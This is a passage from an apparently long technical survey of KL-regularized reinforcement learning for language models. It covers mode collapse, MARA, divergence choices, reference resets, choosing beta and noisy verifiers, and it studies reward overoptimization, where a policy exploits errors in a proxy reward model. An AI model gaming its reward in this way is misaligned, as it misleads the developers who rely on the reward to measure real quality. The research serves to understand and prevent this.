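$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\exp\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta+\eta}\Big).$$

With $\eta = \beta$, the ratio between the two methods falls from 20 to $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. But the bonus flattens the whole reference distribution, so it also makes unlikely wrong answers and garbled text more common relative to ordinary text with the same reward.

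To test whether collapse happens in practice, GX-Chen and colleagues prompted a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across a range of $\beta$ values and several random seeds, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two answers. In most runs this was 1, which was already more likely under the original model.

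This goes beyond what the theory predicts. The two answers have equal rewards, so the optimum keeps the original model's ratio, and a run that ends with almost nothing but 2s has moved away from that optimum. It probably did so because leaving the optimum lowers the objective very little when the penalty is weak. A policy's objective falls short of the maximum by $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the optimal policy. If the optimal split were 60 to 40, a policy that always answered 1 would fall short by only $0.001 \times \log(1/0.6) \approx 0.0005$ at $\beta = 0.001$. Sampling noise during training can easily outweigh a difference that small.

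### Changing the reward to keep rare solutions

The crossover condition suggests a remedy, which GX-Chen and colleagues call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It gives each good output just enough extra reward to make up for its lower reference probability. In every batch of samples, MARA picks out the outputs with a reward of at least some threshold $\tau$. Among these, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, $z$. The others then receive the reward

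$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

and outputs below the threshold keep their original reward. Substituting this into the tilted formula gives every output above the threshold the same weight, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\exp(r(z)/\beta)$. In the example with two methods, the rare one gets a bonus of $0.1 \times \log 20 = 0.30$, and the optimal policy uses each method about half the time.

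Giving each good output the reward $r(z)$ and the anchor's reference probability would produce the same policy. MARA therefore removes the effect of differences in reference probability among outputs above the threshold, including the useful differences. Garbled text that ends in the right answer gets the same target probability as a clear solution, and a larger bonus. This may matter little while the policy seldom samples such text, but above the threshold the optimal policy no longer distinguishes good writing from bad, because an output's own reward only determines whether it passes.

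In many MARA runs on the task with 1s and 2s, the model learned to produce both numbers about equally often without losing accuracy. The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on creative prompts against a learned reward model, and scored the results with a second reward model not used in training.

| Method | Training reward | Second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
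|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

RLOO, the algorithm that MARA modifies here, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The standard errors are about 0.1 for the second reward model and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds of answer, so only the forward-KL version shows a difference larger than the noise, and not by much. Neither version recovered the semantic diversity that RL had removed.

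The other application was drug discovery, where a chemical language model writes molecules as text and compute-intensive simulations supply the reward. The goal is to find as many different high-scoring molecules as possible within a fixed number of simulations. Adding MARA to REINVENT, a leading RL method for this problem, increased the number found by 4% to 12% across two tasks with two score thresholds each. In several of these comparisons, the gain was no larger than the variation between runs. Broader measures of structural variety stayed about the same, as expected, since MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual molecules without regard to how similar the molecules are.

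*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome. It argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure toward collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. If the update treats the divisor as a constant, it increases $\sum_o r(o)\log p(o)$, which is largest when outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards. Adding a KL penalty then interpolates between this distribution and the reference model. For equally correct answers, the proportional distribution is uniform, as in MARA.

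### Forward KL and other divergences

The usual penalty is the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the textbook contrast between a mode-seeking reverse KL and a mass-covering forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, applies to models too simple to match their target. A flexible model can match the target under either divergence, so the effect on diversity depends on the target that each penalty creates. Switching to the forward KL therefore does not necessarily protect diversity.

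To find the target for the forward KL, we maximize $\sum_y \pi(y)r(y) + \beta\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\pi(y)$ subject to the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivative equal to a constant $\Lambda$ gives $r(y) + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y) = \Lambda$, and hence

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is slightly above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. This assumes that some output with the highest reward has positive reference probability. Two outputs with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio, so the forward KL doesn't help a rare solution catch up with a common one. For the example with two methods at $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are as follows.

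| | Common method | Rare method | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| Reverse KL | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.02% |
| Forward KL | 87.9% | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| Reverse KL with MARA | 50% | 50% | 0.01% |

The forward KL does change how fast low-reward outputs lose probability. Since $\Lambda$ is at most $\beta$ above the highest reward, an output whose reward is $\Delta$ below the highest keeps at least a fraction $\beta/(\beta+\Delta)$ of its reference probability. Under the reverse KL, the corresponding factor shrinks exponentially in $\Delta/\beta$. The forward KL therefore keeps more probability on good answers that the reward slightly undervalues, but also on bad ones.

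Using the forward KL also removes the rule that an output with zero probability under the reference model must have zero probability under the optimal policy. Suppose every output the reference model can produce has a reward of 0, and one output it never produces has a reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the forward-KL optimum gives that output a probability of 90%. However, a training run that samples from the policy would be unlikely to find it, because the policy starts as the reference model.

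Despite these reservations, other divergences can help in practice. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) study a common side effect of RL with verifiable rewards. Accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rises, but the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts (pass@k) often falls. They argue that the reverse KL speeds up this narrowing of the policy and that omitting the penalty does not prevent it. Their method, DPH-RL, uses either the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It estimates the penalty on samples from the initial model, which keeps training the policy on what it could already do. On mathematics and on writing database queries, both pass@1 and pass@k improved, and the models forgot less about other tasks.

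With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every problem. At the exact optimum, pass@k therefore rises for every $k$ on any problem that the reference model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. A measured fall must come from training that misses the optimum, or from changes that transfer poorly from one problem to another. The forward KL is well suited to preventing such a fall. In the earlier example of a reply that the reference model gives 10% of the time, dropping the reply produces a reverse KL of only 0.11 nats but an infinite forward KL.

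The protection has limits. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with five recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a JS penalty. With all five, accuracy improved for a long time and then fell abruptly. They attribute this to the loss of distinct solution strategies, which they define as groups of responses that training updates reinforce or suppress together. They prove that if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to $\beta$, the optimum under either penalty puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. For KL, this follows from the log-odds rule, under which a strategy that starts at 10% probability reaches at least 99% once its lead is $6.8\beta$.

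The theorem's assumption that each whole strategy has one reward makes a large difference. For example, suppose two equally common strategies succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and $\beta = 0.05$. If the policy can reweight individual responses, it can favor the successful attempts of both strategies, and the better strategy becomes only about twice as likely as the other. If the policy can choose a strategy but can't influence whether the attempt succeeds, only the average rewards matter, and the odds become $e^{0.4/0.05} \approx 3{,}000$ to 1. Success is then like the coin that chose the second letter in the earlier example. Real models are presumably somewhere between these two cases.

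Huang, Xu and Li prevent the collapse by prompting for several strategies during training and balancing how fast each one improves. This raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi models.

*SAGE* (2026) keeps the reverse KL, because removing it can let a model exploit flaws in the reward, but reshapes the reference distribution with a guide function $q(x,y)$ based on signals such as the model's own uncertainty. Where several continuations look plausible, the guide favors the less common ones. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k on difficult mathematics benchmarks. If the guide multiplies the reference probabilities, then by the log-odds rule it has the same effect as adding $\beta\log q(x,y)$ to the reward. Developers can then make the same correction in either the reference or the reward, as they can with MARA.

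### Resetting the reference

Another option is to replace the reference model during training. In a reference reset, a copy of the current policy becomes the new reference, and training continues with the same $\beta$.

If every round reaches its optimum, the result is easy to work out. The first round multiplies the original reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and each later round does the same to the output of the round before. After $k$ rounds,

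$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\Big(\frac{k\,r(y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

which is the optimum of a single round at $\beta/k$. Resets therefore weaken the penalty, even though the measured divergence may suggest otherwise. With Gaussian rewards of standard deviation 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, every round ends 2 nats from its own reference. After four rounds, the policy is 32 nats from the original model. In the example with an exploit, four rounds at $\beta = 1$ lead to the optimum for $\beta = 0.25$, where the true reward is far below its starting value.

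NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes resets during prolonged RL training (ProRL). The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems with verifiable rewards, using $\beta = 0.0001$. They found that the KL term came to dominate the loss as the policy moved away from the reference, which made the updates smaller. So whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving, they reset the reference and the optimizer state. Over eight successive runs, pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

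How much of this came from the resets is hard to tell, because most of them coincided with other changes, such as new data, a penalty for responses that never end, or more samples per prompt. The clearest evidence that resets helped is the second run, which used the same settings as the first. The first run had become unstable, and scores began to rise again after the reset. The resets must have helped by changing how training proceeded rather than by changing the optimum. At $\beta = 0.0001$, the exact optimum already gives wrong answers essentially no probability, so dividing $\beta$ by a small number changes almost nothing.

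Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold standard, and reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries.

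| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed $\beta$ worked as well as resetting the reference. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ with resets have the same optimum as one round at 0.06. The two versions reached similar proxy rewards after about five rounds' worth of training, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Ackermann and colleagues also kept the original reference and lowered $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which gives the same sequence of optima. This was better than a constant $\beta$ but worse than resetting.

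If all these runs had converged, they would have produced the same policy and the same gold reward. At least some of them therefore stopped short of the optimum, and the resets led to a better policy. Ackermann and colleagues explain this by the sharpness of the reward. Very similar responses should be about equally good, so a reward model that scores them very differently must be wrong about some of them. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy reward, where small changes to its weights lower the reward a lot, probably depends on such errors. Within each round, the reward rose quickly and then leveled off. As training continued, the gradients shrank, the peak flattened, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current outputs. The next round started from this region, where the reward model was more reliable, and the new reference kept the policy close to it, which a weaker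 penalty toward the original model does not do.

The proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, so for language models the explanation is supported only by experiments. The best support is that penalizing large gradients directly, with no KL term, also worked. On a general instruction-following dataset, this method won 59.2% of comparisons for a 3-billion-parameter model, against 52.8% for a KL penalty. Resets won only 49.2%, and for a 1.5-billion-parameter model they did worse than the ordinary KL penalty on two of three seeds. Resets have a clear advantage on summarization, but not on every task.

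### Training without a reference model

Without the reference model, only an entropy bonus keeps the policy random. Maximum-entropy RL maximizes $\mathbb{E}[r]$ plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy. Its optimum is proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, so the log-odds rule no longer has a reference term. This objective is equivalent to using a reference model that assigns every string the same probability, sensible or not.

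If the reference model is uniform over strings, the reward has to compensate for the number of bad ones. Suppose that $10^{120}$ of the roughly $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses are sensible. For sensible text to make up half of the optimal policy's output, its reward would have to exceed that of the rest by about $806\alpha$. An ordinary reference model already gives sensible text much more probability than a uniform one does, which removes the need for most of this reward difference.

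Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested this objective on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They divided the entropy term by the length of the response, since otherwise the policy could increase its bonus by writing more. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where KL-penalized training works well, all three sizes overoptimized quickly with every entropy coefficient. At $10^{-7}$, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized even at half that rate and never improved on its starting point, while the same model with a KL penalty was stable at $10^{-6}$.

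The entropy bonus did not stabilize the successful runs. The smallest model did about as well with the bonus coefficient set to zero, and entropy tended to rise in the runs that overoptimized and fall in the stable ones. Each setting had only one run, so the odd result for the middle size may be chance. Still, the contrast with the KL-penalized runs suggests that a reference model helps by favoring particular outputs, and that randomness alone cannot replace it.

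Training without a reference model can work when the data are fixed. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO, a popular relative of DPO with no reference model, follows from the maximum-entropy objective in the same way that DPO follows from the KL-regularized one, except that SimPO also uses two practical additions, division by length and a fixed margin by which the preferred response should win. They suggest that the margin and the fixed dataset partly replace the reference model. In online training, the policy generates its own data and has neither safeguard.

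### A reference that is too narrow

A bad reference model can be worse than a weak penalty. Rudner, Lu and colleagues found this in simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), before KL regularization became common for language models. Their reference policy was a neural network fitted to a small number of expert demonstrations. For each state, it output a Gaussian over actions with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$.

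For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$ and the same standard deviation as the reference, the penalty is $(\mu-\mu_0)^2/2\sigma_0^2$, as in Kappen's continuous-time problem. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their means differ by 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If both standard deviations are 0.05, the same difference in means gives a divergence of 50 nats. The gradient that pulls the policy's actions toward $\mu_0$ is proportional to $1/\sigma_0^2$, so it is 100 times as strong in the second case.

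Rudner and colleagues found that as the reference network was trained on demonstrations, its standard deviation shrank toward zero in states that the demonstrations never reached. It should have stayed large there, since the network's predicted actions were poor. The KL penalty then held the robot to bad actions most strongly where the reference had the least data, which made learning slow and unstable.

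Setting a minimum for $\sigma_0$ would keep the divergence finite, but the penalty would still pull the policy toward bad actions in unfamiliar states. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. With this reference, KL-regularized training clearly outperformed the best existing methods on several walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

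When the passive dynamics have little noise, control incurs a large KL penalty, and the controller has no information about whether the low noise is justified. The log-odds rule has the same consequence for text when the reference model is confidently wrong. If the model gives the right answer $e^{-20}$ times the probability of a wrong one, the right answer's reward must be $20\beta$ higher for the two to be equally likely after fine-tuning.

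## Choosing the regularization strength

The exact solution takes $\beta$ as given, so developers have to choose it separately. They use values from zero to about 1.

### A price or a budget

A developer can set a penalty $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence and let the policy diverge as far as the extra reward justifies. Alternatively, the developer can limit the divergence to $K$ nats and maximize the expected reward within that limit.

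Fixing the coefficient $\beta$ and fixing a limit on the KL divergence lead to the same set of policies, because the tilted distributions make up the reward–KL frontier. The optimal policy for a given $\beta$ has the highest expected reward of any policy with the same KL divergence. The best policy under a limit of $K$ nats is the optimal policy when $\beta$ equals the frontier's slope at $K$. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves this equivalence for RLHF and for an alternative that finds the equilibrium of a game between two policies. In the two-letter example, a limit of 0.47 nats and $\beta = 0.5$ give the same policy.

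With many prompts, a budget on the average divergence is equivalent to using one $\beta$ for all of them, but a separate budget for each prompt generally implies a different $\beta$ for each. For the earlier pair of prompts, the Gaussian rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy diverges by 2 and 0.5 nats, and the average gain in proxy reward is 1.25. If each prompt instead gets a budget of 1.25 nats, the average divergence is the same, but the average gain falls to 1.19. The implied values of $\beta$ are 0.63 and 0.32, so another nat would increase the reward twice as much on the first prompt as on the second.

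A fixed $\beta$ is therefore more efficient if the proxy reward is accurate. But the rewards for a prompt can also vary a lot because the reward model makes large errors on it, and a fixed $\beta$ then allows the most divergence where the reward is least reliable. Limiting the divergence on each prompt would reduce the damage.

### The scale of the reward

Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so rescaling the reward changes the relative strength of the penalty even if the configured $\beta$ stays the same.

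Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, gives the example of three responses with scores of 1, 0 and −1, or of 100, 0 and −100. The ranking is the same. If the responses start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, tilting gives the best one a probability of 67% in the first case and almost exactly 100% in the second. Kaddour's method standardizes the scores within each group of responses, which makes the two cases identical and largely removes the need to tune the coefficient. (The KL term in this method measures divergence from a recent policy, not from a fixed reference model.)

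GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the success rate is $p$, the scaled rewards for a right and a wrong answer differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This difference is 2 when the policy succeeds on half its attempts and about 10 when it succeeds on one in a hundred. The same $\beta$ is therefore about five times weaker relative to the reward on the harder problem, and its effective strength changes as the success rate changes during training.

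Learned rewards have an arbitrary scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent labels lead to larger score differences. Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on noise-free labels, which left the scores miscalibrated, so they rescaled the scores after the RL runs. They thought the timing probably didn't affect their RL results, because the Adam optimizer is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. That argument works for runs without a KL penalty, which most of theirs were, but with a penalty, rescaling the reward before training would have led to a different policy.

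Sometimes the reward's scale can't be recovered. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes its reward from two checkpoints of a teacher model, one from before RL and one from after. The log ratio of their probabilities is the teacher's reward divided by the teacher's $\beta$, plus a constant for each prompt, by the same inversion that DPO uses. The checkpoints don't determine the reward and $\beta$ separately, so no single coefficient for the student can suit every pair of models. The method instead adjusts the coefficient during training according to the sign of the average reward signal.

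### Why the control problem does not supply a value

In a physical control problem, the control penalty can represent fuel or effort, which makes $\beta$ part of the problem. In fine-tuning, the KL penalty doesn't measure a resource being used. As $1/\beta$ increases, the expected reward under the tilted distribution changes at a rate equal to the reward's variance under that distribution, so it never decreases. If the reward measured everything the developer cared about, a smaller $\beta$ would therefore never be worse, and the best choice would be the limit $\beta \to 0$. A positive $\beta$ is best only if the reward has errors, the developer wants to keep some of the reference model's behavior, or the training algorithm requires it.

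With reward errors, the best $\beta$ is where the true reward $g$ stops rising, so that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(g, r) = 0, \qquad \eta = 1/\beta.$$

In the three-output example this happens at $\beta \approx 0.41$. In the Gaussian model that reproduced the best-of-n curve, the true gain is $a'\eta - b'\eta^2$, where $a'$ is the initial slope of quality against proxy score and $b'$ is the strength of the downward bend. Setting the slope of the gain to zero gives

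$$\beta_{\text{best}} = \frac{2b'}{a'}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\text{best}} = \frac{a'^2}{8b'^2}.$$

For $a' = 0.8$ and $b' = 0.2$, the best $\beta$ is 0.5, giving a divergence of 2 nats and a true gain of 0.8. For a better proxy with $b' = 0.1$, the best $\beta$ is 0.25, giving a divergence of 8 nats and a true gain of 1.6.

It is safer to choose $\beta$ somewhat too large than too small, both in this model and on Gao and colleagues' RL curve. In this model, a $\beta$ twice the best value loses a quarter of the possible gain, but a $\beta$ half the best value loses all of it. The losses are smaller on the RL curve, where stopping at half the best $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ loses about 15% of the peak gain and going to twice the best value loses about 39%.

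That advice assumes that the true reward rises at first, but it doesn't always. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three responses. The reference model gives A and B almost half the probability each, and C very little. C is the best response for users on average, and A is much better than B. But almost all the comparisons that involve A or B are against C, and a small minority's strong preference for B gives B a higher fitted reward than A. A budget of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats is too small to move most of the probability to C but large enough to put nearly all of it on B. This leaves users worse off than the reference model does, whereas a much larger budget would have moved the probability to C.

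Finding the peak requires some measurements of the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds it for best-of-n, soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson by solving numerically for the setting where the marginal benefit is zero. It needs true rewards for a sample of outputs only once, for calibration. The same approach works for tilting if samples from the reference model are reweighted, but only when the peak is close to the reference model, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence. When the peak is farther away, it is more practical to collect true ratings of the trained policy's outputs and check whether higher proxy scores still go with better ratings within each prompt.

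A developer may also value something about the reference model that the reward leaves out, such as its style or its range of answers. Suppose each nat of divergence causes a real loss of $\gamma$. In the Gaussian model, the best price becomes

$$\beta = \frac{2b' + \gamma}{a'}.$$

With a perfect proxy ($a' = 1$, $b' = 0$), the best $\beta$ equals $\gamma$. For the first proxy above, setting $\gamma = 0.4$ raises the best $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1. In practice nobody knows $\gamma$, and a single number is a crude summary because each nat of divergence counts equally, whether it comes from a harmless change of greeting or the loss of a useful skill.

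Finally, the penalty can help training even when the reward is exactly right. Kaddour trained a small transformer to reverse sequences of seven binary tokens, rewarding it only when the whole sequence was correct. GRPO ended with an error rate of 14.5% with a KL penalty and 66.6% without it. For sequences of eight tokens, the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%. A policy that always answered correctly would maximize the unpenalized objective, so the penalty must have helped the algorithm learn rather than given it a better target. This is a toy task, but the effect was large and averaged over 20 seeds. The best $\beta$ for this purpose can't be derived from the exact solution, because it depends on the optimizer, the batch size and how rare rewards are.

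### A budget that grows with the data

Aouad and colleagues draw a rule for the budget from their bound on the true gain. More comparisons justify more divergence, but only logarithmically:

$$K \sim \log(pM),$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the probability that a response is a suitable answer to a given prompt. With a smaller budget, the policy misses improvements that the data could support. With a larger one, it risks overoptimizing the proxy.

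The budget grows slowly with the number of comparisons $M$. For $p = 0.01$, the exact expression from the bound, $\log(1+2pM)$, gives a budget of 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. If proxy rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the matching values of $\beta$ are 0.44 and 0.24, so 500 times as much data reduces $\beta$ by slightly less than half.

Applying the rule directly requires a value for $p$, and it isn't clear how to measure one. For 300,000 comparisons, the budget is 6.4 nats if $p = 0.001$ and 11.0 nats if $p = 0.1$. These budgets describe what is possible, but the theory only guarantees $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, which is 2.0 nats for 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$. To turn a budget into a $\beta$, a practitioner would also need to know the spread of the proxy reward and how much of the policy's divergence contributes to the reward. PPO's true reward peaks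 at a much larger divergence than best-of-n's, so a budget calibrated on one would be wrong for the other.

The rule is more useful for updating a budget that already works. If a team has found the peak for one dataset and then collects ten times as many comparisons, the two expressions give an increase of 1.2 to 2.3 nats. This is still an extrapolation, because the experiments behind the rule did not train policies.

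### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in PPO runs with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy reward model of the same size. At a given KL divergence, a stronger penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably change the gold reward. The penalty only made each run level off sooner, so it affected the gold reward much like stopping an unpenalized run early. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold rewards, they set it to zero in all their other RL experiments.

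Early stopping is what the idealized form of reward maximization would produce. Without a penalty, its policy after training time $t$ is the tilted distribution with $\eta = t$. A penalty adds a pull back toward the reference model, so that

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = 1 - \beta\eta, \qquad \eta(t) = \frac{1-e^{-\beta t}}{\beta}.$$

Both runs pass through the same distributions in the same order. The penalized run slows down and stops at $\eta = 1/\beta$, while the unpenalized run continues. At any divergence, both would have the same proxy reward and the same gold reward.

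The gold rewards fit this picture, but the proxy rewards don't, because real PPO runs lie below the frontier. A penalty moves the runs closer to it by discouraging changes that don't affect the reward. The frontier describes only the proxy reward, so the theory doesn't require the gold reward to rise as well. Still, it is a little surprising that the gold reward didn't rise, at least at small divergences, where a higher proxy score usually means a better response. The extra proxy reward seems to have been almost entirely error.

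Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. They also point out that PPO already limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, which indirectly slows divergence from the original model. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

If the result holds, the choice takes less compute, because saved checkpoints from one unpenalized run cover the whole range of divergences, while a search over $\beta$ needs a separate run for each value. Knowing where to stop still requires measuring the true reward at each checkpoint.

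### Aiming at a target divergence

Adaptive controllers let developers choose the divergence and have the software find $\beta$. *Pixelis* (2026), a visual reasoning agent, uses a PID controller, the standard feedback device behind thermostats and cruise control. The target is 0.15 nats per token, with an acceptable range of 0.10 to 0.20. If $e_t$ is the measured divergence minus the target and $I_t$ is the running sum of these errors, the update is

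$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\big[1 + 0.30\,e_t + 0.05\,I_t + 0.10\,(e_t - e_{t-1})\big],$$

with limits on $I_t$ and with $\beta$ kept between 0.001 and 100. If the divergence is steady at 0.25 nats per token, the first update raises $\beta$ by 3.5%, and later updates raise it faster as the sum grows. *Pixelis* reports that this settles faster and overshoots less than a controller that uses only the current error.

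A controller of this kind compensates for the scale of the reward and for differences between random seeds, but the developer must still choose the target. A per-token target allows more total divergence for longer responses. For example, 0.15 nats per token adds up to 75 nats over 500 tokens. A target can also be too large for the problem. In the two-letter example, the frontier ends at 1.39 nats, where the policy always earns the full reward. A controller with a target of 3 nats would keep lowering $\beta$, and the further divergence would not increase the reward.

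Others test a few values. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) trained a language-model agent with PPO to play the survival game Crafter, with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 or 0.3. Performance was best at 0.1 and nearly as good up to 0.2. At 0.05, the agent collapsed into writing a single plan at the start of the game. At 0.3, it stayed so close to the reference model that it kept attempting invalid actions. The value that was too low and the value that was too high differed by only a factor of six, and both would change if the game's rewards were rescaled.

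### Reasoning training with little or no penalty

Many recipes for verifiable rewards have no KL term. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO all omit it because staying close to the reference model might limit reasoning performance.

The exact solution partly supports this choice. A pass/fail reward has only two scores, and tilting doesn't change the average true reward of the responses at either score. For a single prompt, the expected true reward therefore depends only on how often the policy passes. If passing responses are better on average than failing ones, the expected true reward keeps rising as $\beta$ falls toward zero, even if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. In that case, the only reasons for a penalty are behavior that the check doesn't measure and the stability of training.

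Long training runs often collapse. Lu and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty prevents this by comparing GRPO at $\beta = 0.001$, the value used for DeepSeek-R1, with GRPO at $\beta = 0.04$. The larger value delayed the collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. Their method has no KL penalty and instead varies the instructions and answer formats during training. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 51.8% of test questions, compared with 48.4% when trained with GRPO at $\beta = 0.001$. Training also stayed stable for longer, although it can still collapse eventually.

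They attribute the lower accuracy at 0.04 to the policy staying too close to the base model, but the coefficient alone doesn't explain this. Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time. Always solving it requires a divergence of at least $\log 100 = 4.6$ nats, which adds a penalty of 0.18 but raises the expected reward by 0.99, so the exact optimum would lose almost no accuracy. More likely, training in practice produces a much larger divergence than the minimum. If the policy diverges by 0.01 nats per token over a 3,000-token solution, the total is 30 nats and the penalty is 1.2, which exceeds the reward for a correct answer.

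*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of $\beta$ values. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained without a penalty until its accuracy on competition problems peaked, and training then continued with the best checkpoint as the reference model. With no penalty, accuracy fell immediately. With $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved briefly and then fell. At $\beta = 1$, it was stable but stopped improving. Using the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate quickly.

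The training reward, which measured whether the answer was correct, kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell. So the cause was overfitting to the training problems, not a faulty reward. The tilted distribution can't describe this overfitting because it is the optimum for each prompt separately, whereas training a network on one problem also changes its answers to others. Huang and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the direction of the KL divergence. Raising $\beta$ greatly reduced the reverse KL, which the penalty measures, but had much less effect on the forward KL, which is large when a policy stops using solutions that the reference model still produces. Instead of adding a penalty, they put one correct response from the reference model into every group of training samples and optimize a mixture of the policy and the reference model. This kept accuracy rising for much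 longer.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study a noisy verifier that accepts correct answers with one probability and wrong answers with another. They define $J$ as the first probability minus the second, so a perfect verifier has $J = 1$ and one that guesses has $J = 0$. In their model of GRPO without a penalty, the outcome depends only on the sign of $J$. The policy eventually gives only correct answers if $J$ is positive and only wrong ones if it is negative. As long as $J$ stays positive, noise only slows learning.

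In a test of this without a KL penalty, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on Python problems with artificial errors in the verifier. The model solved about 13% of validation problems before training. After two passes through the data, it solved 20.8% with a perfect verifier, 13.4% at $J = 0$, and only 0.16% at $J = -0.1$.

According to their equations, any positive $\beta$ replaces the all-or-nothing outcome with a stable mixture of right and wrong answers. They did not test this prediction experimentally, but the tilted distribution implies the same result. If the policy can't predict the verifier's mistakes, a correct answer's expected reward is $J$ higher than a wrong one's, so the optimum multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by $e^{-J/\beta}$. For a reference model that is right half the time and a verifier with $J = -0.1$, the stable mixture contains 52% wrong answers at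 $\beta = 1$, 73% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.995% at $\beta = 0.01$.

With this kind of noise, no finite $\beta$ is best. When $J$ is positive, a smaller $\beta$ always gives more correct answers. When $J$ is negative, every finite $\beta$ makes the policy worse than the reference model, and only a better verifier can fix this.

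## How trained language models depart from the exact optimum

Choosing $\beta$ fixes a target, the tilted distribution, but training may not reach it. This is the only explanation for some policies in earlier sections, such as those that converged on one answer when two were equally good. Too little sampling or training time causes part of the gap. But some common training code follows the gradient of a different objective, and a model may be unable to represent the target.

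### The cost of estimating desirability

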